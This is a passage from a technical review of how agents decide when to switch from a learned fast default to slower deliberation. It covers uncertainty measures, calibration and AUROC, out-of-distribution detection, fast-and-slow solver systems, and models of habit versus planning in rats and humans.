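|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.92 bits | 0.24 |
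| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, but left is wrong | 0.08 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

When each of the four members splits evenly between the two routes, the routes may be equally good, and the robot can take either. When the members confidently disagree, at least two of them are wrong, and it makes sense for the robot to stop and plan. Soar similarly distinguishes indifference from a tie. When all four members are confidently wrong, the error doesn't show up in any of the scores.

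An even split is harder to interpret than the arithmetic implies, because four members that had learned nothing about the fork might also produce one. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) notes that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, and that existing estimators perform near chance when the data are ambiguous. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, also question whether total uncertainty divides neatly into two parts. The division depends partly on the model. For example, a robot with a tide table can predict when a road will flood at high tide, but the flooding appears random if the robot has no table.

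The method also needs ensemble members that differ from one another. Gillis and Trappenberg describe low-compute ensembles whose members share most of their weights and turn out nearly identical. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) reports a related collapse of epistemic uncertainty in large models.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches accuracy, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It *discriminates* if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect separation.

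A trigger needs discrimination above all. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does nothing to pick out the errors. Here it is beside two other invented models, each with six right answers out of ten:

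| Model | Confidence | Calibrated? | AUROC | What a trigger can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all ten answers | Yes | 0.5 | Fire on everything or on nothing |
| B | 80% on five answers (four right), 40% on the other five (two right) | Yes | 0.71 | Fire below 60%: catches three of four errors, with two false alarms |
| C | 99% on the six right answers, 95% on the four wrong ones | No | 1 | Fire below 97%: catches all four errors, with no false alarms |

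Model C's confidence scores provide the best trigger even though the model is badly overconfident. Recalibration could make those scores match its accuracy, but it would not help model A. As *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) points out, AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, and a strictly increasing adjustment does not change that ranking.

Language models that answer factual questions look more like model B. Yona and colleagues found that published AUROC values cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%, reducing errors to 5% of the answers given required withholding 52% of the correct answers. If an agent deliberated instead of withholding, each of those correct answers would be a false alarm. The share of correct answers withheld was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it fell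 below 5% only when AUROC reached 0.95.

### Setting the threshold

The simplest way to set a threshold uses only familiar data. Mittag and colleagues record a trained agent's scores under normal conditions and, for most detectors, set the threshold at a high percentile of those scores. A threshold at the 95th percentile gives false alarms on about 5% of familiar steps. This method can't control the rate of misses, because the data contain no unfamiliar situations.

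With labelled cases, a designer can set the trigger's threshold to limit the error rate among decisions that do not trigger deliberation. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) checks such a threshold by computing an upper confidence bound on that error rate over many random splits of the data.

A threshold can also be based on the losses from errors and deliberation. If an error loses 10 points, and deliberation loses 1 and always finds the right answer, the agent should deliberate whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%. This rule needs calibrated confidence estimates. Model C's confidence never falls below 95%, so it would never deliberate, and would make all four errors that a threshold of 97% would have caught.

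Each procedure depends on future cases resembling the ones used to set the threshold. Gillis and Trappenberg make the same point about *conformal prediction*, which guarantees, for any model, how often its set of candidate answers will include the right one. The guarantee requires new cases to be interchangeable with the calibration cases, and distribution shift breaks that condition.

### Growing confidence far from the data

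*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of network becomes more confident as inputs become stranger. These networks are built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region the score for every class is a linear function of the input.

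As an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, it eventually enters a last region and stays there. From then on, each class's score changes at a constant rate, and in almost every direction one class's score rises relative to all the others. The network uses an exponential function to convert gaps between scores into probabilities. With two classes, a gap of 0.5 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 62%. Ten times further out, ignoring constant terms, the gap is 5 and the probability is 99.3%.

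Hein and colleagues checked this by multiplying images of random noise by a growing constant until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median constant was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, because the theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values have a fixed range. But when the researchers forced the pixels back into that range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the inputs.

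Rescaling a network's probabilities after training does not remove its high confidence on inputs far from the training data. Training on noise images with a penalty for confidence greatly reduced the problem, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proved that an extra class can dominate the original ones far from the data. These remedies apply to inputs that are extremely far away, however, and a photograph of an unfamiliar animal is not that far from the data.

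### Unfamiliar images with higher likelihood

A generative model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Such models estimate probability density directly, which seemed a way to detect unfamiliar images without relying on a classifier's confidence. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained one on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. New images of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Averaging five models made almost no difference. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles.

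The house numbers received higher likelihoods because their pixel values had roughly the same average as those of the training images but varied less. Suppose a model learns that adult heights spread widely around 170 centimetres. Its density is highest at 170, so a row of shop mannequins that are all 170 centimetres tall gets a higher average likelihood than a crowd of real people. Nalisnick and colleagues raised the likelihood of images just by making them greyer. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the failure is most common when the new images are simpler than the training images.

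A follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), proposed testing whether a likelihood is typical of the training data, so that an unusually high likelihood also counts as a warning. The test worked in several of the hard cases.

### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Better scores have not produced a detector that works everywhere. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 image classifiers, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. At those thresholds, detectors that used scores based on the classifier's outputs also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average.

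Li and colleagues attribute the failure to what these networks learn. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required the features that separate dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. Larger networks with broader training learn more such features, but slowly. Epistemic uncertainty has a different weakness, which is that it shrinks as training data accumulate, even though inputs unlike those data still occur. In one of their experiments, more training data made detection worse. A diffusion model, a newer type of generative model used in many image generators, also failed to detect unfamiliar images.

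This criticism applies only partly to deliberation triggers. Li and colleagues count it as an error when a familiar but ambiguous photograph gets a high uncertainty score, because the photograph is not from a new distribution. But it may be right for a trigger to fire on that photograph, since the default response could well be wrong. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores and found that simple probability scores were the best at catching ordinary errors on familiar kinds of image. For unfamiliar images, the best score depended on the network's design and on how different the images were, which a designer seldom knows in advance. Measurements of the trained network could be used to choose a good shortlist of scores for a closely related network, but for several other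 types of network, the resulting shortlist was no better than a random one.

Predicting how much a model's accuracy will drop after the data shifts is also difficult. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which covers 10 prediction methods and 29 sets of shifted data, found that the methods work for some shifts, such as artificial image corruption, but not for all the complex shifts that occur in practice.

With language models, the options are whole sentences, so ordinary entropy would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. *Semantic entropy* solves this by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and computing the entropy over the groups. Yona and colleagues cite an average AUROC of 0.79 for it across 30 combinations of model and task. But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero.

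### Novelty and relevance

A new input can be harmless. For example, a hospital's new scanner may produce slightly noisier images that a classifier still reads correctly, and flagging each one would waste the doctors' time. Li and colleagues think that designers should often want a model to handle such changes instead of flagging them, but that this aim can conflict with detecting unfamiliar inputs. When they trained a network to be uncertain about a varied set of outside images, it became better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar object, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%.

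A familiar input can also be dangerous. Mittag and colleagues introduced nine kinds of fault into a simulated lunar lander. One delayed the recorded readings by up to ten steps. A pilot who relied on those readings might fire the engine too late, but scores based on distance or density had nothing unusual to detect, because the lander had produced each reading a moment earlier. Prediction error was the best detector for this fault, with an AUROC of only 0.70. Its AUROC was 0.64 on a fault that changed the lander's motion only when the main engine fired.

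Across all nine faults, prediction error averaged 0.87, density 0.73, ensemble disagreement 0.72 and Mahalanobis distance 0.65. These results come from one simple game and one trained agent, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. The benchmark also counts every step after a fault begins as abnormal, whether or not the agent should act differently. A trigger that fired on all of those steps would score perfectly, even if the agent's usual response was still right on most of them.

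## Architectures that pair a fast solver with a slow one

Detecting an unfamiliar situation helps only if something better than the learned default then takes over. Several research groups have built complete systems in which a fast solver passes some problems to a slower one. Such a system can perform badly because its trigger fires at the wrong times, the slow solver gives poor answers, or the handover goes wrong, for example when a good answer arrives too late to use.

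### How SOFAI chooses a solver

*Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) describes SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI", a family of designs in which a fast solver always answers first. The fast solver relies on past experience, takes about the same time regardless of the problem's size, and reports how confident it is in its answer. A first check accepts the answer if the confidence is high enough, or if too little time or memory remains to do more. Otherwise, a second check estimates how much the slow solver would improve the answer, and starts it only if the expected improvement justifies the resources it would use. The system stores both solvers' results and running times and uses them in later decisions.

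The second check estimates the value of computation, and the first makes that estimate unnecessary when the answer is probably good enough. The estimate is based on past results. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues assumed that the system had enough experience with exactly the same problem, which it lacks in an unfamiliar situation.

Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Slow Planning*, turned the checks into exact rules. Once the system has solved 20 problems of a given type, the first check accepts a fast plan if

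confidence × past accuracy ≥ 0.6

Past accuracy is the average share of goals that the fast solver's earlier plans achieved. Until the fast solver has supplied 20 of those solutions, the system treats its record as perfect. The second check starts the slow solver if

1 − 0.4 × (estimated time ÷ remaining time) > share of goals achieved × past accuracy

Suppose the fast solver is 90% confident and its past accuracy is 0.6. The product is 0.54, so the plan fails the first check. If the slow solver would need half the remaining time, the left side of the second rule is 0.8. Even if the fast solver's plan achieves every goal, the right side is only 0.6, so the slow solver starts. In that case, the fast solver's poor record has caused a false alarm. To guard against the opposite error, the system works out what each fast plan would achieve and turns to the slow solver if the plan would meet fewer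 than half of the goals.

### Results in planning and navigation

Fabiano and colleagues tested SOFAI on 700 block-stacking puzzles, with a limit of 60 seconds each. The slow planner alone solved 586, and the best version of SOFAI solved 671. On 240 problems about what several agents know, including what they know about each other's knowledge, the planner solved 149 and SOFAI solved 222. With SOFAI, average time rose from 12.3 to 18.5 seconds on the block puzzles but fell from 42.7 to 14.5 seconds on the knowledge problems, where the slow planner often ran out of time.

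Part of the improvement came from counting a plan as a solution if it achieved at least half of the goals. The system still solved 181 of the knowledge problems when the fast solver picked an old plan at random. Nearly half of the gain of 73 therefore did not depend on how well the fast solver chose plans.

Trusting the fast solver too readily also hurt performance. One version accepted the fast solver's plans 115 times instead of 86 and solved only 197 of the knowledge problems. Fabiano and colleagues think this version had fewer chances to store new solutions from the slow planner. If so, the trigger limited what the system could learn as well as affecting which solver it used on each problem.

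*Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) shows the same dependence on experience. Its agent crossed a nine-by-nine grid with penalties for certain moves, cells and colours. The agent moved on to the second check if it had made no more than 200 earlier decisions in a cell, if the trip was going worse than usual, or if its confidence was 0.4 or below. It made 1,000 trips on each of 10 grids, mostly using the slow solver at first and the fast one more often after about 450 trips. Overall, it earned more reward in less time than either solver alone.

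Each grid stayed the same throughout, so the experiment shows a system learning when to stop deliberating, not when to start again. If the penalties had moved after the last trip, the agent's count of past decisions would still have been high, and its confidence would have reflected rewards from the old grid. The check on how the trip was going could have detected the change, but only after the agent had incurred some penalties.

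### Testing the answer instead of trusting the confidence

Later versions of SOFAI rely less on confidence. In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) paired an ordinary language model with a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. A program tests each of the ordinary model's answers. In graph colouring, it looks for connected points with the same colour, and in debugging, it runs the repaired code on test cases. The ordinary model then receives a list of its errors and tries again, up to 15 times. If it still fails or stops improving, the reasoning model takes over.

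When colouring graphs with 25 points, the combined system solved 42% of problems and the slow solver, a reasoning model, solved 2% alone. In debugging, the figures were 70% and 37% for Python, and 73% and 40% for C++. The comparison is uneven because the reasoning model alone got no feedback from the tests. In graph colouring, it solved too few problems to add much as a fallback, so most of the combined system's successes must have come from repeated attempts with feedback.

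In graph colouring, the reasoning model did better when it received only the original problem, while in debugging it also benefited from seeing failed attempts. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that a bug usually needs a local repair, whereas a wrong colouring may need a complete revision.

Yan, Fabiano and Abate (2026), in *Dual Process Motion Planning*, took a similar approach to planning robot paths around obstacles. A neural network proposes a path, the system simulates it, and a slow planner takes over if the path hits an obstacle or misses the goal. The two slow planners they tried were model predictive control, which optimises a stretch of future movement, and control barrier functions, which adjust each step to avoid collisions.

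| Slow planner | Success alone | Success with the network first | Average time alone | Average time with the network first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 84.8% | 85.1% | 5,708 ms | 4,979 ms |
| Control barrier functions | 82.0% | 84.1% | 657 ms | 983 ms |

The simulation shows exactly which paths fail, so the trigger did not limit the results. The benefit depended on how often the network succeeded and how much time each success saved. With model predictive control, average time in open spaces with a few large obstacles fell from 3,439 to 1,473 milliseconds. In a long corridor of staggered barriers, it rose slightly because the network almost never found a path. With control barrier functions, the slow planner was already so fast that trying the network first took longer overall.

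Yan and colleagues also tried giving model predictive control the rejected path as a starting point. This did not consistently save time, and it reduced the success rate to 83.6% because the rejected path could steer the planner back to the region where the network had failed. The first move the chess masters thought of biased their search in a similar way. Yan and colleagues considered using the network's confidence to choose which rejected paths to pass on, but found it too unreliable.

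Testing the answer is an excellent trigger when a good test exists. But a simulation, like Shakey's plan checks, can detect only the problems that its model of the world includes.

### Waiting for a plan when uncertainty is high

When a program can't test the fast solver's answer, designers often use the solver's uncertainty to decide when to call the slow one. Two related studies used FrozenLake, a game in which an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. A policy trained by trial and error supplies the fast moves. The program estimates uncertainty by running the policy many times with random parts of the network switched off and comparing the predictions, as if they came from an ensemble of networks.

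Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, sent uncertain moves to a language model, which served as the slow solver. This brought no consistent gain on maps of the size used in training. They then tested a policy trained on eight-by-eight maps on smaller ones, where it almost always failed on its own. Its uncertainty passed the threshold at every step, so the trigger detected the change, and success was limited by the slow solver. On four-by-four maps, the agent reached the goal 95% of the time with language models of 32 or 72 billion parameters, and never with models of 3 or 7 billion.

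An agent's uncertainty about its own move does not show whether an adviser can help. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates uncertainty about which action is best from uncertainty about what the adviser will answer, and points out that neither alone makes it worth asking the adviser. The agent's uncertainty does seem to remain informative beyond the simplest settings, since *ASK in the Dark* (2026) found that it was in three partially observable environments.

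In *When in Doubt, Plan It Out*, Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) changed how the learned policy hands control to the planner. A language model with only 2 billion parameters drafts a whole plan, and a program simulates the plan and returns it for correction if it leads into a hole or stops short of the goal. The agent then follows the plan to the end, with repairs if it slips off course. According to the paper's detailed description, planning starts with the first observation, while the agent keeps moving under its learned policy. If the policy's epistemic uncertainty passes 0.1, the agent stops and waits for the plan, up to a time limit.

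| Map | Combined system reached the goal | Policy alone | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 98% | 93% | 47% |
| 6 × 6, slippery | 93% | 64% | 47% |
| 8 × 8 | 100% | 79% | 42% |

The improvement seems to come mainly from the handover. On the slippery map, an earlier method called SayCan used the language model about as often, but requested one step at a time and reached the goal only 53% of the time. However, the slow solver received the full map and a hand-written simulator, and an ordinary search program could also have used these to find a route.

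Gavenski and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1, just above the policy's average uncertainty of about 0.09 on validation maps. They took a higher value to mean that an observation was unfamiliar, but many familiar observations could exceed the threshold too. If uncertainty on familiar maps were spread evenly between 0 and 0.18, for example, the average would be 0.09 and 44% of familiar observations would exceed 0.1. They also used the same threshold on all three kinds of map, which is justified only if a given level of uncertainty means the same thing on each. Most importantly, the threshold works only if the policy becomes uncertain when it is wrong.

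The design makes the policy's confident errors less dangerous, because a finished plan takes over no matter how certain the policy is. The uncertainty threshold matters only while the plan is unfinished. Gavenski and colleagues did not test the system without the threshold, so its contribution is unknown.

### Escalating a fixed share of decisions

In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small language model proposes each action, and a large one replaces the proposal if the average probability the small model gave to the action's words is below a threshold. *ReDAct* sets this threshold using 100 calibration episodes, aiming for about five calls to the large model per episode. Setting the threshold this way doesn't control how many errors the trigger catches.

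On text-based household tasks, the small model succeeded 68.3% of the time and the large model 78.3%. Combining them raised the success rate to 80.8% while using the large model for only about 15% of steps. But calling the large model at random moments gave 77.0%, so most of the improvement over the small model came from calling the large one occasionally, and only 3.8 points came from choosing when to call it.

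The trigger was the weaker part. Its AUROC was 0.68 on steps the large model had judged right or wrong, and it mostly called the large model late in an episode, as the small model became more uncertain after going off course. The calibration was also imperfect, because Piatrashyn and colleagues had recorded the small model's uncertainty while it worked alone, but help from the large model changed the situations it met afterwards. In use, the trigger called the large model about 3.6 times per episode instead of five.

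### Stopping to think in real time

None of these environments changes while the slow solver works. In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026), an independent researcher, tested a fast and slow pair in the video game *Doom*, where enemies keep moving. Every half second, a small decision model chooses a command from a list, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door, and gives a probability for each option. A larger reasoning model takes over when any of five signals appears:

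- The top probability has been below a threshold for three decisions in a row.
- The player has barely moved for five seconds, with no enemy in sight.
- Three of the last six commands could not be carried out.
- At least 80% of the decisions in the last 15 seconds were the same command.
- The player has reached no new part of the map for 15 seconds.

The first signal measures uncertainty and the others measure progress, as SwiftSage's triggers mostly did.

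Before the live games, Bailo tested nine untrained decision models on 600 recorded command choices. Five had similar accuracy, between 0.54 and 0.60, but their AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, and the two most accurate had the least informative confidence. Choosing a fast solver by accuracy alone would therefore have produced a poor trigger for deliberation.

Even the AUROC of 0.89 overstates how well that model's confidence predicted its mistakes. The model was right in 98% of fights and never right about when to leave through the exit, and it was more confident in fights, so its confidence separated the situations it handled well from those it handled badly. Within a single type of situation, its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. This signal works as long as the same situations stay easy, but if a new kind of enemy made fights difficult, the model could lose them and be just as confident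 as before.

On the recorded choices, using this coarse signal to escalate the least certain 30% of decisions raised accuracy from 0.56 to 0.75, close to the 0.76 that a perfect trigger would have reached. This was 0.15 more than escalating 30% at random. To avoid overstating the gain, Bailo also chose the model and the escalation rate on half of the games and measured the gain on the other half. The average gain over random escalation was 0.13, or 0.08 when the options appeared in random order. The reasoning model alone scored 0.69, and the combination was not reliably better than that. Without step-by-step reasoning, the gain fell by about half.

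However, the rule-based program that supplied the correct answers for the recorded test never counted exploring as correct, although exploring turned out to be the most useful command in live play. Each escalated decision also took a median of 1,300 tokens of reasoning. This was far too many for a game that needs two decisions a second, so one round of thinking had to guide many decisions in the live games.

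Bailo ran 33 live three-minute games, three with each variant. No variant reached the exit. The table gives averages per game for the main variants, including a control in which the same five signals triggered a fixed command to explore.

| Fast model | Response to the signals | Map cells visited | Doors opened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | None | 77 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Main model | Reasoning model's plan | 83 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
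| Main model | Fixed "explore" command | 83 | 9.7 | 2.7 |
| Model with AUROC of 0.89 | None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model with AUROC of 0.89 | Reasoning model's plan | 66 | 8.7 | 0.7 |
| Model with AUROC of 0.89 | Fixed "explore" command | 81 | 9.0 | 3.7 |

The trigger clearly helped the second model, which stood still for the whole game without it. But following the fixed command covered at least as much ground as following the reasoning model's plans. The reasoning may have prevented some deaths, though the difference in deaths could be due to chance, given one author, one map and three games per variant.

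In the three variants that differed only in their signals, 25 plans failed, all at a closed door. Bailo had told the slow solver that some doors need keys, but the game's description of a closed door did not show whether it was locked. In 17 of these cases, the reasoning model concluded in its written thoughts that it needed a key, and it tried opening the door only once. Without the advice about keys, it went back to collecting items.

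The handover was also slow. In most variants, a plan took effect a median of 9 to 29 seconds after the picture it was based on, and by then the player might have moved to a different room.

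## Learning when to plan

Most triggers in these systems depend on rules or thresholds that a designer chose. An agent can also use its record of rewards and errors to learn when to think. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, have proposed several ways to do this, some to explain experiments with rats.

In a typical experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever to release a food pellet and then enter a tray to collect it. Researchers then make the pellets unattractive, for example by pairing them with illness, while the rat has no access to the lever. When they let the rat press the lever again, they deliver no food, so it can't discover that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. Rats press much less than before if their training was moderate, but about as much as before if it was extensive.

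Reinforcement learning has two methods of choosing actions, one matching each result. In *model-free control*, which is a learned default, the agent looks up a stored value for each action, a single number summarising the reward it has led to in the past. In *model-based control*, which is deliberation, the agent uses a model of what each action leads to and works out the value by planning ahead. The stored value of pressing contains no information about pellets, so it stays high when the pellets lose their appeal. A rat that plans can predict that pressing will produce a pellet and use the pellet's new value straight away.

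### Choosing the more certain estimate

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, asked which method an animal should rely on when the two disagree. Both estimate the same quantity, the probability that action a in situation s will eventually bring a reward the animal wants, provided that it chooses well afterwards:

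Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, the sum runs over all situations s′, and "max" selects the best action a′ in each. At the end of the sequence, the value is the probability of reward. The planner learns these probabilities and calculates Q from them whenever it needs a value. The model-free controller stores Q itself and, after each step, moves it towards the stored value of the situation that followed.

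Each controller also keeps a variance, which measures how unsure it is of its estimate. For each action, the animal uses the estimate with the lower variance:

use Q(planned) if Var(planned) < Var(stored), otherwise use Q(stored)

The variance covers only epistemic uncertainty, not chance.

Early in training, the planner's estimates are more certain because planning makes better use of limited experience. A new fact about the pellets immediately changes its estimate for every action that leads to them, whereas stored values update one step at a time, starting with the action closest to the pellets. But Daw and colleagues assume that each step of planning adds some error, because a real animal has to take shortcuts. After long training, the stored value of pressing the lever becomes the more certain estimate, and the simulated rats stop responding to the change in the pellets.

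The model also predicts two exceptions. Entering the tray is the last step before the food, so it takes less planning than pressing the lever. When rats learn two actions for two different foods, they have less experience of each, which makes the stored values less accurate and affects planning less. In both cases the simulated rats keep planning after long training, and real rats remain sensitive to the change, although the evidence about the tray is weaker. Brain lesions suggest that the two methods depend on partly separate circuits, since some lesions stop rats from forming habits and others make even moderately trained rats ignore the change.

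This rule can fail to trigger deliberation even when the need is obvious, because it compares how certain the two estimates are but not how far apart they are. Suppose that after long training both estimates for the lever are 0.8, with a variance of 0.01 for the stored one and 0.02 for the planned one. When the pellets become unattractive, the planned estimate falls to 0. If the variances stay the same, the rat still uses the stored 0.8 and presses the lever.

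### Weighing information against delay

The rule also saves no time, because both controllers must finish before the animal can compare them. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, make this criticism and propose a rule that decides whether to plan at all. They cite classic observations that rats in T-shaped mazes pause at the junction and look from one arm to the other before choosing. The pauses become much rarer after extensive training, which suggests that practised rats skip the planning.

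Their rule uses only the stored values and the uncertainty around them. Let Q₁ be the stored value of the best action and Q₂ that of the second best. If planning revealed that the true value of action a was x, the gain would be:

- Q₂ − x, if a is the best action and x is below Q₂
- x − Q₁, if a is any other action and x is above Q₁
- 0 otherwise

The *value of perfect information*, VPI(a), is the average gain over all possible values of x, weighted by their probability. The animal plans if

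VPI(a) > R̄ × τ

where τ is the time planning takes and R̄ is the average reward the animal has been earning per unit of time. Like the value of computation, VPI is zero when thinking could not change the choice.

Suppose pressing a lever has a stored value of 5, and pulling a chain is equally likely to be worth 2 or 6, for an average of 4. If the chain turns out to be worth 6, the animal gains 1 by switching to it, so the information is worth 0.5. If planning takes two seconds and the average reward is 0.2 per second, the animal gives up 0.4 by planning, which is less than 0.5, so it should plan. If further training narrows the chain's possible values to 3.5 and 4.5, neither exceeds 5, so the information is worth nothing and the animal should just press the lever.

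Keramati and colleagues simulated the lever experiment with 40 and 240 training trials. After 40 trials, the simulated animals were still planning when the food lost its value, and their preference for the lever disappeared at once. In the 240-trial version, the animals had stopped planning after about 100 trials, so they kept pressing. As trials without food accumulated, the average reward fell and the stored values of the two actions moved closer together, until planning was worthwhile again.

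The same delay appeared when they simulated an experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues, in which people learned by trial and error whether to touch a screen after each of two symbols. The correct responses then switched without warning. People responded slowly while learning the first rule, faster once they knew it, and slowly again after the switch. In the simulation, planning restarted only after several trials under the new rule, because the stored values had to become uncertain first. An agent can recover this way only if it can survive its early mistakes.

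The rule also assumes that planning always gives the right answer, which is false when planning has no better information about a new situation than habit does. Because the rule uses only stored values and past rewards, it doesn't explain how a spoken warning could make someone start to think, as warnings did for drivers on a familiar road. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) later replaced the choice between planning and habit with a choice of how far ahead to plan, and in which directions, before relying on stored values for the rest.

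### Tracking errors in the human brain

In 2014, Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty tested a related rule on people in a brain scanner. According to Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator*, participants moved through on-screen rooms to collect coloured coins. In some rounds only one colour was worth money, so they had to plan a route to it. In others every coin was worth money, which favoured habit. The researchers also varied how likely a move was to lead to the expected room.

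The model that best fitted people's choices measured each controller's reliability by its recent errors and gave more control to the more reliable one. The model-free controller's errors are unexpected rewards, and the planner's are unexpected changes of situation (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019, *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*). Tracking these errors takes little computation, so choosing between the controllers doesn't cancel out the effort that habit saves.

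Two regions at the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, seemed to track these reliabilities. Their connection with an area involved in habits changed depending on which controller was more reliable, but the researchers found no such change in their connections with planning areas. O'Doherty suggested that habit may be the default and that the brain plans by inhibiting it. The scans show a correlation, so they don't establish that these regions cause the switch.

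A rule based on relative reliability can turn planning off in a confusing environment. Kim and colleagues had 24 adults do a similar task with two or four options at the second step. Each move led to one of two rooms, with odds of either 90/10 or 50/50. People planned more when there were more options, but fell back on model-free control when the moves were also unpredictable. This may be sensible, since a planner with a poor model can waste time and still be wrong. An unfamiliar situation can therefore reduce confidence in deliberation as well as in the default.

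The two controllers may also be less separate than these models assume. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) found that both methods influenced people's choices. Activity in the ventral striatum also reflected both, though researchers had expected it to reflect only model-free learning.

### A switch trained by reward

In these models, researchers wrote the switching rule and the agent learned only the quantities in it. In *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017) trained the switching rule itself. Their agent had to fire a spaceship's thrusters once so that the gravity of nearby planets would carry the ship to a target 11 time steps later. One network proposed a thrust, and a second, the manager, decided whether to use it or test it in a simulator. After each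 test, the first network could propose a better one. The agent could run up to ten simulations.

The manager learned by trial and error to minimise

total loss = L + nτ

where L measures how far from the target the ship ended up, n is the number of simulations and τ is the cost of each. In scenes with five planets, an agent that always used its first proposal had an average L of 0.583. With repeated tests in an exact simulator, L fell to 0.068. The manager ran more simulations on harder scenes, and its total loss was typically 15% lower than that of the best agent with a fixed number of simulations. With a learned simulator, which was less accurate, the reduction was 11%.

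The manager did less well when it could choose between two simulators. It mostly used the more accurate one, but only 9% of the versions beat the best fixed number of simulations. Hamrick and colleagues attribute this partly to a term in the training objective that rewarded varied choices. When simulations were heavily penalized, this term made the manager keep running them when it should have acted immediately. The way a trigger is trained can therefore make it start unnecessary deliberation.

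The manager received a full description of each scene, and the same generator produced the training and test scenes, with planets of similar mass at similar distances. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn to tell easy problems from hard ones of a familiar kind, but it didn't test what the manager would do with an unfamiliar kind of scene.

### A trigger that receives uncertainty instead of the scene

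Labiosa and Hanna designed their trigger for unfamiliar situations. It is a *meta-policy*, a learned rule that chooses between acting on the default and deliberating. They tested it in five environments. In Box Push, the agent must push three boxes onto target squares, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In DoorKey, it must find a key and unlock a door. In Fetch, it must move a robot arm around obstacles, and in Maze and Navigation, it must find a route.

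The fast policy is an ensemble of four networks that learned by imitating the planner. Each environment had 20 tasks, each a particular layout with a start and a goal, and the fast policy trained on only half of them. The planner uses A*, a standard search method, with a perfect model of the environment. It can make short, medium or long plans (5, 10 or 15 steps in Box Push), and the agent carries out the whole plan without reconsidering.

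Every action takes one unit of time, and planning adds half a unit per step. A ten-step plan therefore takes 15 units, five to compute and ten to carry out, while ten fast moves take 10. The return is the negative of the total time, so a return closer to zero is better. The meta-policy learned from these returns by reinforcement learning. At each decision, it receives the fast policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal, its own previous choice, and the same information from the previous three decisions.

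The table compares the meta-policy with agents that always made the same choice. The last column counts decisions rather than moves because one decision to plan covers several moves.

| Environment | Meta-policy | Always fast | Best fixed plan length | Meta-policy's decisions to act fast |
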